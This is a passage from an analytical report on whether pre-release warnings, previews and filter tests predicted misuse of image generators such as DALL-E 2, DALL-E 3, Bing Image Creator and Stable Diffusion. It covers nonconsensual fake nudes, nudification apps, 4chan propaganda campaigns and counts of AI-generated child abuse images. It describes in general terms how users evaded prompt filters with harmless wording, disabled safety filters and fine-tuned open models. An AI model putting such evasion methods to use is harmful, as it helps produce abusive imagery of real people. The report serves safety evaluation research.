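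The method is a poor fit for the warnings about image generators. Lehner and colleagues excluded predictions that depended on a condition, and OpenAI's main warning applied only if guardrails were too weak, so it would not have qualified. The five tests are cruder than a Brier score, but they use the warnings as they were written.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A developer who takes a warning seriously may prevent the harm, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. DALL-E 2 may be an example. Researchers later got sexual images past OpenAI's safeguards, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they knew of no evidence that anyone had used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

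The best way to check such a warning is to look at a similar model without effective safeguards, such as Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues report that communities devoted to nonconsensual images formed within months of its release. This supports the view that OpenAI had identified a real danger and largely kept it off its own service.

The comparison is imperfect, however. Once Stable Diffusion was available, anyone who wanted such images had little reason to try to get past DALL-E 2's filters, so the lack of large-scale abuse after August 2022 may be due as much to Stable Diffusion's availability as to the filters. Before August, OpenAI had chosen DALL-E 2's first users or admitted them from a waitlist. The two models also had different training data, and Stable Diffusion's contained a substantial amount of sexual material.

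Without such a comparison, a forecaster could excuse any false alarm by claiming to have prevented the harm. Warnings can also draw attention to a misuse, as OpenAI's staff believed the press coverage of GPT-2 had done.

### Reported cases and actual cases

Nobody sees all the misuse that occurs. In 2020 the security company Sensity described a free bot on the messaging platform Telegram that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic fake nudes. According to ASIS's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women*, users had publicly shared these images of about 104,852 women by the end of July that year. New Zealand's Classification Office cites the same figure but also says people used a Telegram bot found by Sensity to make images of more than 680,000 women. If both figures are right and refer to the same bot, the public images showed fewer than one in six of the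 victims.

This gap probably differs between kinds of misuse. A propagandist makes a fake picture of a politician so that many people will see it, and journalists look for such pictures during elections. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may share it with only a few friends, and outsiders learn of it only if someone complains. Counts of known cases would therefore overstate how common political fakes are relative to sexual ones.

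Counts can also rise because people report more, or because an organisation counts more things. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 14 times as many reports involving generative AI in 2024 as in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues point out that these reports covered generated images of abuse, but also guides to grooming children and nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude.

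### Deepfakes before 2022

Harm that follows a release may have other causes. People made fake sexual images long before Stable Diffusion, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. In 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfake videos, almost double the number seven months earlier. *Mapping the deepfake landscape*, the company chief's summary of the findings, reported more than 134 million views on the four largest deepfake pornography sites. Deeptrace had a commercial interest in the subject, because it was among the first firms to offer protection against deepfakes, as DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* noted.

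Most of the pornographic videos showed famous women, but abuse of private individuals was also growing before 2022. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) describes the Telegram bot as a successor to the notorious 2019 program DeepNude and notes that the bot had a simple interface that worked on a phone. ASIS reports that 70% of the women whose images the bot altered were private individuals, and that the number of publicly shared images rose by 198% between May and July 2020.

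These figures show that the harm was growing fast, though they can't be added together because one counts videos and the other counts women in still images. If the number of deepfake videos had kept doubling every seven months, it would have increased 32-fold in just under three years without any text-to-image model. A steep rise after August 2022 is therefore weak evidence that Stable Diffusion was to blame, unless the rise was steeper than the earlier trend or the abuse itself changed.

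### Measuring what a release added

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already made possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it when a developer releases a model's weights, and worked through them for NCII:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. For NCII, they named individuals and online groups who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
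2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. They pointed to Photoshop, face-swapping tools and the Telegram bot.
3. Describe the existing defences. The older software had already spread too widely to control, but social media platforms could remove the images, and a nonprofit organisation, Stop NCII, coordinated removals between them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People could fine-tune an open model to produce sexual images of a specific person, and others could then use the result without expertise. Users could easily get round the safeguards, and real cases had already harmed people.
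5. Consider how easily society could defend itself. Many image generators ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was not generally feasible. Acting against versions tailored to make NCII was.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. People would go on misusing models already released even if later ones were safer, and could share the images on encrypted or anonymous platforms.

In a 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII, but that the risk they added for automated searches for software vulnerabilities was low at the time. They also examined one earlier study of misuse for each of seven threats, and found that only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. The NCII study showed that open models were driving the growth of services that make such images, but did not compare open models with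 Photoshop or with closed models.

Their conclusion about NCII is plausible, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Telegram bot already let people with no expertise make a fake nude of a specific person. Image generators mainly added flexibility. The bot could only undress someone in an existing photograph. Kamachee and colleagues describe how people could fine-tune a diffusion model on three to five pictures of someone, then place that person in any scene they could put into words. Outsiders developed this fine-tuning technique and the easy-to-use apps that followed, so Stability AI shares responsibility for the increase with them.

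The word "considerable" also doesn't give a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to replace it with a number, for misuse of language models. Analysts use historical frequencies and incident reports to estimate each step of a harmful scenario without AI, then estimate how much AI adds. For NCII, they would need a count of victims before 2022, which nobody has.

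Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method covers only known risks, so it would not have revealed a misuse nobody had thought of. It also does not weigh the added harm against the benefits of releasing a model.

### Objections to marginal risk

Critics worry most about the choice of baseline. A developer can compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which they used. If every company compares its model with the latest ones, each release can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies still have no shared baseline.

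The blog post *marginal risk is bs* adds a moral objection. It argues that if a laboratory had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding another laboratory that was equally careless would not excuse it. Yet *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research group GovAI, reports that some AI companies allow similar reasoning in their policies, which let them weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI argues that a company can't easily tell how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work, and may therefore add to the danger by mistake.

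*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the same concern about recklessness but recommends measuring marginal risk for harms that existed before AI, as long as analysts express the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a tenfold increase in fake nudes could mean a thousand more victims or a million, depending on how many there were before.

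These objections apply mainly to companies deciding whether to release their next model. An analyst studying a past release can use a fixed baseline. For Stable Diffusion, the natural choice is the period before 2022, when deepfake pornography was already common and growing. A moving baseline would hide much of the harm, because once Stable Diffusion's weights were public and nobody could recall them, each later image generator could seem to add very little.

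## Did previews and filter tests predict evasion in real use?

Filter evasion is the easiest of OpenAI's 2022 predictions to compare with numbers. The company tested parts of its safeguards before release, counted rule violations during the DALL-E 2 preview, and did both in more detail for DALL-E 3. None of these measurements directly shows how often the public will get forbidden images from a service. Tests on training data show what a model can draw, previews show what invited people do with it, and filter tests show how a safeguard handles requests chosen in advance.

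### Filtering the training data

OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data so that the model would be bad at making them. Its staff defined the forbidden categories, collected a few hundred examples of what did and did not belong in each, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. OpenAI set the classifiers to err toward removing too much, because it is much easier to train a model to do something new later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters took out about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not belong in any forbidden category.

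To check its filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, its previous image generator, with identical settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. When staff asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the copy trained on filtered data generally produced less of that material. This supports OpenAI's prediction that a model trained on unfiltered data would make explicit images. But OpenAI gave no figure for the difference, and it ran the comparison on GLIDE, so the result did not show how often DALL-E 2 would produce such images for someone determined to get them.

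The comparison also revealed an unexpected side effect. When asked for a chief executive, the unfiltered copy drew mostly men, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filters had removed more pictures of women because its data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and because its classifiers might also be biased. The captions supported this, as filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent.

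OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of picture that the filters had removed disproportionately. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. With this weighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" both came within about 1% of the original.

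Four years later, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection this kind of filtering provides. In *No Safe Dose*, they trained the same image model several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of which were adversarial (likely to draw out unsafe images), and used a classifier to judge the results. The table shows the four versions trained on about 8 million images each.

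| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Even the version trained without unsafe pictures produced unsafe output for 16.6% of prompts. The researchers traced part of this to the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, which had already been trained on web data. When they replaced it with an encoder trained to avoid unsafe associations, the rate fell to 9.6%, and they could not fully explain the rest.

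The 16.6% comes mostly from adversarial prompts, so it does not predict what ordinary users would see. Safe prompts led to unsafe output about 1% of the time regardless of the training data, which the researchers attributed to classifier errors. The share of the cleanest model's images rated unsafe ranged from 9% to 19% across four classifiers, but under all four, more unsafe training data led to more unsafe output.

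Filtering worked best against nudity and sexual content. The version trained on the original data produced nudity in 4.5% of all outputs, compared with 2.7% for the version trained on clean data. The researchers found no clear link between the training data and outputs showing hateful content or self-harm. A picture can humiliate a group of people by combining things that are harmless separately, so a model trained without hateful pictures may still be able to make them.

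Later training can also undo some of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which their classifier flagged as unsafe, and its rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggested this may be partly because the extra training had made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic. A developer's measurements before release may therefore not apply to altered copies of an open model.

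### The DALL-E 2 preview

The preview gave OpenAI its first figures on how people used DALL-E 2. On 18 May 2022, six weeks after the announcement, Jang reported that users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% as possible violations of its rules. Human reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images broke the rules, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

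OpenAI did not say how many images users had downloaded or shared. If they had downloaded or shared all 3 million, OpenAI would have flagged at most 1,500 images and confirmed about 450, or 0.015% of the total.

OpenAI reported in late September that users were making over 2 million images a day, and in November that they were making over 4 million. The next table applies the preview's rates to these volumes, again assuming that users downloaded or shared every image.

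| Period in 2022 | Images | Flagged, at most | Confirmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, 6 April to 18 May | 3 million in total | 1,500 in total | 450 in total |
| Late September | 2 million a day | 1,000 a day | 300 a day |
| Early November | 4 million a day | 2,000 a day | 600 a day |

At September's volume, a rate that had produced at most 450 confirmed violations in six weeks would have produced up to about 9,000 in a month. OpenAI's September and November announcements give no violation rate, so nobody can check this extrapolation against them.

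There are good reasons to doubt that the rate stayed the same. According to Fortune (2022), OpenAI described the first testers, most of whom had ties to the company, as a select and screened group. Platformer reported that the preview later grew to a few thousand people, but each of them still had an invitation that many others wanted. OpenAI could easily identify anyone who broke the rules, and they could lose access to a tool with few equals. From 28 September, anyone could sign up, including people who wanted the service only for forbidden images and had little to lose from a ban.

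The rate could also have fallen. OpenAI improved its filters over the summer, and from August the most determined users could go to Stable Diffusion and turn off its safety filter. The preview could not show which of these effects would be larger.

The figures also exclude images that users viewed but did not save, violations that OpenAI's detection system missed, and attempts that the prompt filter blocked, all of which a forecaster would want to know about. OpenAI sensibly asked early users not to share realistic faces, but this discouraged the behavior that would have shown how people might use the model against real individuals.

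Invited users are more useful for finding a model's unintended faults than for predicting attacks, because they run into those faults much as anyone else would. During the preview, users flagged biased images, and in July OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 responded when a prompt did not specify a person's race or gender. After the change, users in the company's own evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

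A preview can also miss a problem simply because it is small. Suppose that one image in 10 million shows some serious fault, whoever asks for it. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in a preview of 3 million images is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 26%.

At 2 million images a day, it would appear about once every five days.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks for models that write text. The method calculates how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest requests to estimate the highest risk in a larger sample. When 900 requests were used to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. However, the method assumes that later requests resemble the test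 requests, so a larger or better-analysed DALL-E 2 preview would still have had the problem that its users were unrepresentative of later ones.

### Tests of DALL-E 3

OpenAI previewed DALL-E 3 and tested particular safeguards. A few people tried an early version in ChatGPT, and some trusted users tried it on Discord. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from this alpha trial and found about 3,500 images of public figures, under 2.6% of the total. Sometimes these images appeared even though the user had not named anyone. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse more requests, blocked more names and added a classifier to catch public figures in finished images.

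OpenAI then tested the new safeguards on two sets of 500 prompts. It used its language model GPT-4 to write the first set, which contained requests for pictures of public figures. With the early version of DALL-E 3, 2.5% of the images showed a public figure, and with the launch version none did. The second set contained requests from the alpha trial that OpenAI had found likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these requests, the image system blocked another 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without public figures.

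A result of zero in 500 is compatible with a small failure rate. If 0.6% of such prompts produced a public figure, a test of 500 would still produce none about one time in twenty. OpenAI called the requests from the alpha trial adversarial, but users had written them for the early version. Someone trying to evade a filter sees a refusal, changes the request and tries again. Running a fixed list of old prompts doesn't test this, so even 0.7% was probably too low a forecast of how often persistent users would succeed.

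OpenAI also built an output classifier for sexual images and improved it in several steps, mainly by correcting the labels on its training images and adding specially made ones. It tested the changes on images from the alpha trial, a hard set of 64 sexual images, and a general set that included harmless images.

| Measure | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images caught, alpha trial | 73.5% | 93.9% |
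| Sexual images caught, hard set | 1.6% | 78.1% |
| Harmless images wrongly flagged | 22.3% | 10.4% |

On the hard set of 64 images, the classifier went from catching one to catching 50, but it still missed 14. OpenAI compared successive versions on these same images, so the classifier might have scored lower on new ones. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of the hard images but also blocked more harmless ones, which matters to a company that wants people to enjoy its product.

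OpenAI relied more on such checks than it had with DALL-E 2 because it had relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training data. It used narrower filters for the most serious material, including graphic sexual images and some hate symbols. Relaxing the broad filters gave it more training data and reduced the bias against women.

OpenAI disclosed its red team's finding that people could still get past prompt filters by describing forbidden things in harmless words, a weakness it had warned about in 2022. The testers also obtained realistic pictures of invented events, including political ones. These findings indicated that evasion would continue, but OpenAI gave no rates.

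### Bing Image Creator in October 2023

Microsoft also planned a slow release of OpenAI's image models through its search engine, Bing. When it introduced Bing Image Creator in October 2022, it wrote that it was "intentionally taking our time" to gather feedback before a wider release (Microsoft, 2022). It moved faster with DALL-E 3, giving selected users access in the last week of September 2023 and opening it to everyone for free on 3 October, the day OpenAI published the model's system card.

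By 5 October, according to the American watchdog group Media Matters, journalists were reporting a coordinated campaign on the anonymous message board 4chan to flood the internet with racist images. The next day, *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), by the investigative group Bellingcat, counted 254 posts on the board's political section that had mentioned Image Creator's web address since 1 October. Users there were sharing photorealistic antisemitic images, guides to making effective propaganda, and advice on avoiding Microsoft's filters.

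Other people used the service to put cartoon characters in jokes about terrorist attacks. The OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* records that Microsoft blocked related prompts and reviewed its safeguards. The problem continued on 4chan, where by November Media Matters had found hundreds of posts linking to the tool. Those posts had more than 100,000 replies in total, many with an apparent AI image.

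OpenAI's published tests were a poor guide to this episode, partly because they covered a different system. OpenAI told Bellingcat that Microsoft used its own safety measures for DALL-E 3. In OpenAI's test with requests from the alpha trial, more than half of the refusals came from ChatGPT, a layer of OpenAI's own product. Bellingcat found that Bing first checked the prompt, apparently against a list of forbidden words, and then checked the image. Users could evade the word list by describing the same thing in other words.

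OpenAI's numerical evaluations also covered demographic bias, sexual images, unintended sexual images and public figures. The company had filtered some hate symbols out of the training data, but it did not report how often DALL-E 3 produced hateful pictures when people tried to make them.

The improvement in the model itself increased the danger. Bellingcat gave the same few prompts to Bing, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Leonardo AI. Bing consistently produced more explicit Nazi symbols and was better at arranging a complicated scene as requested. The comparison was small and informal, but it suggests that the older models had been less useful to propagandists partly because they were worse at following instructions.

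A preview with trusted users would also have lacked the cooperation seen on 4chan. Once one person there found a weakness, hundreds of others could use it without any skill of their own. A rate based on people working separately does not capture this.

The campaign may nevertheless have involved only a tiny share of Bing's users. Microsoft wrote in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* that people had made over a billion images since Image Creator began. If each of the 100,000 replies on 4chan had contained a different Bing image, those images would have equalled 0.01% of one billion. The confirmed violation rate in the DALL-E 2 preview could have been as high as 0.015%. A service could therefore have a violation rate as low as the preview's and still supply a large propaganda campaign.

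OpenAI correctly predicted that people would use harmless words to get forbidden images. But neither the preview nor the tests indicated how quickly people would organise to do it, or that hateful images would be the first serious problem on a partner's service.

### Forecasts from ordinary use

OpenAI has since tried a more direct way of predicting how a model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied models that write text. They took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared how often the new model misbehaved in these replies with how often it did after release.

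They also tested how well OpenAI's usual adversarial prompts predicted the same outcomes. These prompts were real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave, much like the ones OpenAI used to test DALL-E 3. For kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the adversarial prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 92% for the simulation.

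The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that nothing would change, and its average score was no better. One kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 rather than 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. The same difficulty arises when someone applies tests of ChatGPT to Bing.

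OpenAI could not have used this method for DALL-E 2 in April 2022 because it had no earlier public image service to draw on. In September 2023, Microsoft could have run a sample of the requests behind Bing's first billion images through DALL-E 3 and measured how many of the new pictures broke its rules. This might have exposed weaknesses in the word list. The sample would not have included requests from people who came to Bing because DALL-E 3 was better, and Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts depend on future users behaving like past ones.

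### Open models in 2026

Developers of open models can't collect requests in this way, because people run the models on their own computers. Outside researchers instead test the models with prompts meant to produce unsafe images. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), an early study of this kind, sorted unsafe images into five categories. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tested eight open models and found that the risks grew as the models got better at making images.

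Friedrich and colleagues found a similar trend when they ran the same tests on open models released since 2022. Newer models generally produced unsafe images more often, with a steep rise for self-harm and little change for nudity. They cautioned that this does not prove developers have become careless. A model that follows instructions better and draws more realistically will produce more recognisable unsafe images, even if its safeguards are just as strong. The 2022 models probably seemed safer partly because they were less able to produce what users asked for.

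Results from the automated detectors used in such tests can also be misleading. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face with three evasion techniques and found that counting every image a detector flags substantially overstates the practical risk. Some flagged images don't show what the attacker wanted, because disguising the request changed its meaning, and others are too distorted to be convincing. Han and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the image matched the forbidden request and looked plausible.

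By this stricter measure, many of the models kept some of their resistance to unsafe requests, even without a separate filter. People had altered or fine-tuned many of them, so this is evidence that opening a model does not always remove its safety. But Han and colleagues also found a group of high-risk models. Some openly advertised sexual content, while others looked harmless until tested. The researchers reported high-risk cases to Hugging Face.

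The study covers far more downloadable models than earlier work, but the researchers still made the requests themselves. It also doesn't measure how often people use each model, and one popular high-risk model could produce more abuse than a hundred obscure ones. Someone who wants forbidden images can choose that model without evading anything.

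## How did sexual misuse develop once models could be downloaded?

People who downloaded Stable Diffusion in August 2022 could switch off its filter and generate sexual images. Making such images of a particular person, and doing so without technical skill, took several more steps. Researchers, hobbyists and website owners took those steps over the following year, and none of them needed Stability AI's permission.

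### From an open model to a paid service

Stability AI could not enforce its licence against people running the model at home. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the company's beta testers had looked for ways to make sexual images of real people. People who adapted open models rarely kept the safety filter that checks output images. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined 1,141 complete models that developers had tailored to sexual images or other purposes that hosting sites forbid or restrict. Only 45 still included the standard filter, and the developers of eight of those explained how to disable it.

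Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. OpenAI had removed sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, but LAION-5B contained many. Stable Diffusion could therefore draw nudity before anyone altered it, as OpenAI had predicted for a model with unfiltered training data. In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that LAION-5B also contained child sexual abuse material. It is harder to establish how much this material contributed to later abuse, because people went on to train the model further on sexual pictures of their own choosing.

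According to Kamachee and colleagues, people who misused the model in this way targeted celebrities at first. A method for fine-tuning a model on a handful of pictures appeared in September 2022, a month after the release. It has harmless uses, such as drawing the same pet in different settings, but it also meant that people could use a few holiday photographs or a school yearbook to make sexual images of someone who had never been in the news.

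Fine-tuning still required some skill and a good computer. Hobbyists reduced the skill needed by writing simpler software and by sharing models they had already fine-tuned on pornography or on one person's face. Owners of nudification apps then ran the model on their own machines, so customers needed neither skill nor a good computer and only had to upload a photograph and pay.

### Models of real people

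The main site for sharing altered image models is Civitai, which opened in November 2022. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected data on every model there that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The first appeared in the month the site opened, and by the end of 2024 there were 34,439. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 433 times each. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024.

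It is unclear how many of these models people used for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to disclose that a model was meant for making them. The site did not clearly prohibit the models themselves, so an uploader whose sample pictures were innocent broke no rule, whatever people did with the model after downloading it. Some users may also have wanted only non-sexual pictures of a favourite actor.

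The sex of the people depicted suggests that fan art was not the usual motive. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that were based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, another open model, released in August 2024. About 2,080 of them were made to imitate a real person, and 96% of those people were women. On Civitai, models of women had 1.46 million downloads and models of men had 24,000, a ratio of about 60 to one, which ordinary fan art would be unlikely to produce.

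Most of the women were well known. Of the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. Further down the list, the people were less famous. Uploaders had tagged more than 1,100 models with a reference to Instagram, and one woman had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged that they had counted only public models, so the study could not have found many models of private individuals, even if they were common. A man who fine-tunes a model on pictures of his former partner has little reason to publish it, since strangers would not recognise her. For ethical reasons, the researchers also generated no images, so they did not test what the models could do. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one person may make thousands of pictures with a model and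 another may never open it.

The data on uploaders are more reliable. All 34,439 models came from just 2,804 accounts. One account published 975 of them, while half of the accounts published only one each. Users could tip the uploaders, but the tips totaled only about $1,500, so few can have done it for the tips. A small group of enthusiasts provided most of the models, and Hawkins and colleagues suggested that banning such users could slow the supply.

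### Copies that outlast a ban

Wang and colleagues searched more widely, covering eight hosting sites from October 2022 to May 2026. They took 99 search terms from the sites' rules, then had a language model read each result's description and judge what the developer was offering. This produced 23,947 entries. Two experts checked a sample of 500 classifications and agreed with 90% of them.

This total is higher than the number of distinct models, because Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. They called a service harmful if at least one of seven sites forbade or restricted it. About 76% of the entries offered sexual content, but much of this may be legal pornography of people who do not exist, or drawings of cartoon characters. Only 935 entries, about 4%, advertised the likeness of a real person.

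The gap between Wang and colleagues' 935 models and the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had found on one site probably reflects the studies' methods more than a real decline. Hawkins and colleagues could collect everything under one tag, while Wang and colleagues relied on search terms and counted only models whose descriptions plainly advertised a prohibited use. That approach could easily miss a model that carried only an actress's name. Civitai had also tightened its rules in April 2025, between the two studies, which may have removed some models or made their owners more discreet.

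Wang and colleagues add most to earlier studies by describing what happened after that rule change. The day after Civitai announced it, someone copied a large number of entries to an archive site that publishes no content rules. The number of new prohibited models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. By May 2026, the archive listed 997 models that Civitai had removed. These were 12% of the models on the archive and about 4% of all the models, though the study's summary gives 12% as the share of all the models. Banning a model from one site evidently makes it harder to find but doesn't make it unavailable.

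The researchers also tested 170 of the entries on prompts for harmful images and compared them with 18 of the general models they were built on. Another AI model rated each image's harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched the adapted models' advertised purpose, those models averaged 3.42 and the general models averaged 3.07, so the adaptation made a modest difference. These averages cover violence and other subjects as well as sex, but they suggest that the general models could already produce much of what the people adapting them wanted.

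By 2026, people no longer needed their own hardware to use such models. Two companies offered 3,930 of the entries through programming interfaces. People also sold new models. One campaign, which linked 668 entries on three sites, displayed 914 completed commissions, mainly for pornography and copyrighted characters.

### The nudification business

*A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the social network analysis company Graphika, is the best-known early measurement of the apps. Lakatos identified 34 providers of fake nudes, whose websites had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. He also found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services and had at least a million users between them.

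Fortune (2023) wrote that 24 million people had visited the 34 sites, which claims slightly more than the evidence supports. The number is an estimate by Similarweb, a web traffic company, and may count people more than once if they visited several sites. It also includes people who visited without using the services. Neither Graphika nor Similarweb could see how many pictures the services made, or of whom, although Fortune reported that many of the services worked only on women.

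Lakatos concluded that fake nudes had changed from a custom service on obscure forums into an automated business with advertising, referral schemes and online payments. Links promoting the services on sites such as Reddit and X had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of 2023. He thought the main cause was that open diffusion models had become more capable and easier to use, which let more providers make realistic images cheaply. This explanation is plausible, but traffic data cannot confirm it because they do not show which software a website uses.

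Two later counts suggest that growth in visits to the websites slowed. In October 2025, 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reported that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, had found 31 sites with a combined 21 million visits a month. One person can make several visits, so this audience was probably smaller than the one Graphika had measured two years before. Indicator, a news site, found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits that month, only 4% more than six months earlier.

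The three lists contain different sites, and these web counts exclude phone apps and Telegram bots, so total use may still have risen. The owners were still looking for customers. Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September 2025.

### Private individuals and schoolchildren

Surveys are better than website data for finding victims who are not famous, but the results depend heavily on what the surveys ask. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. The share who were victims could be much smaller, because if one boy makes a fake nude of one girl in a school of 1,000 pupils, several hundred may hear about it and answer yes.

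They also cite a British survey from Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, in which 13% of teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. "Experienced" is a broad term. The organisation's own announcement said the teenagers had "encountered" such images, which could include seeing a fake picture of a singer or receiving one of a stranger.

Umbach, Henry, Beard and Berryessa asked about victims more directly in a mid-2023 survey of some 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2% said they had been victims of fake intimate images, and 1.8% reported doing something similar to someone else. This is a large share for abuse that many people associate with film stars. But the survey took place less than a year after Stable Diffusion's release, so some respondents may have been describing pictures made with older tools.

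British children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved pictures the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The fakes were not necessarily all made with AI, and the number may have risen partly because more children learned about the service. The reports do show that the victims include children who are not public figures.

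Children are also among the perpetrators. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is tracking cases in which people make and spread fake nudes with nudification apps. The perpetrators are often classmates of the victim, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC does not give a number for such cases. It has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse images, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

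### Counting images of child abuse

Two organisations publish the most widely quoted figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, looks for such material online and has it taken down. Its analysts inspect each image, so they know what its figures include. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), in the United States, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports from technology companies and the public. Those reports are much harder to interpret.

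IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) lists 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, up from only 13 in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*. The other 4,586 were still images, which is the relevant figure for text-to-image models. The IWF also counts reports, each of which can contain many images.

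| Period | Images and videos | Videos | Still images | Reports with AI material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 | about 7,000 | 193 |
| 2025 | 8,029 | 3,443 | about 4,600 | 491 |
| First half of 2026 | — | — | 6,310 | — |

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while the total rose by 14% and the number of reports rose by 154%, the headline figure in the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The trend therefore depends on the measure used. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF then found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (slightly fewer than the subtraction gives). Girls appeared in 98% of the pictures for which analysts recorded age and sex.

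These counts include only what analysts found, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. Finding one large collection can raise the yearly total even if offenders make no more images than before. For the same reason, the fall in 2025 is weak evidence that offenders made fewer. Children are being harmed whether the number rises or falls, but the data support only the rough conclusion that AI-generated abuse images have remained common since the charity began monitoring them in early 2023.

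The American figures rose far more steeply, but NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 shows that most of the increase had nothing to do with people generating images. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, a 319-fold increase in two years.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
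| Possible abuse images in training data, from Amazon | 1.1 million |
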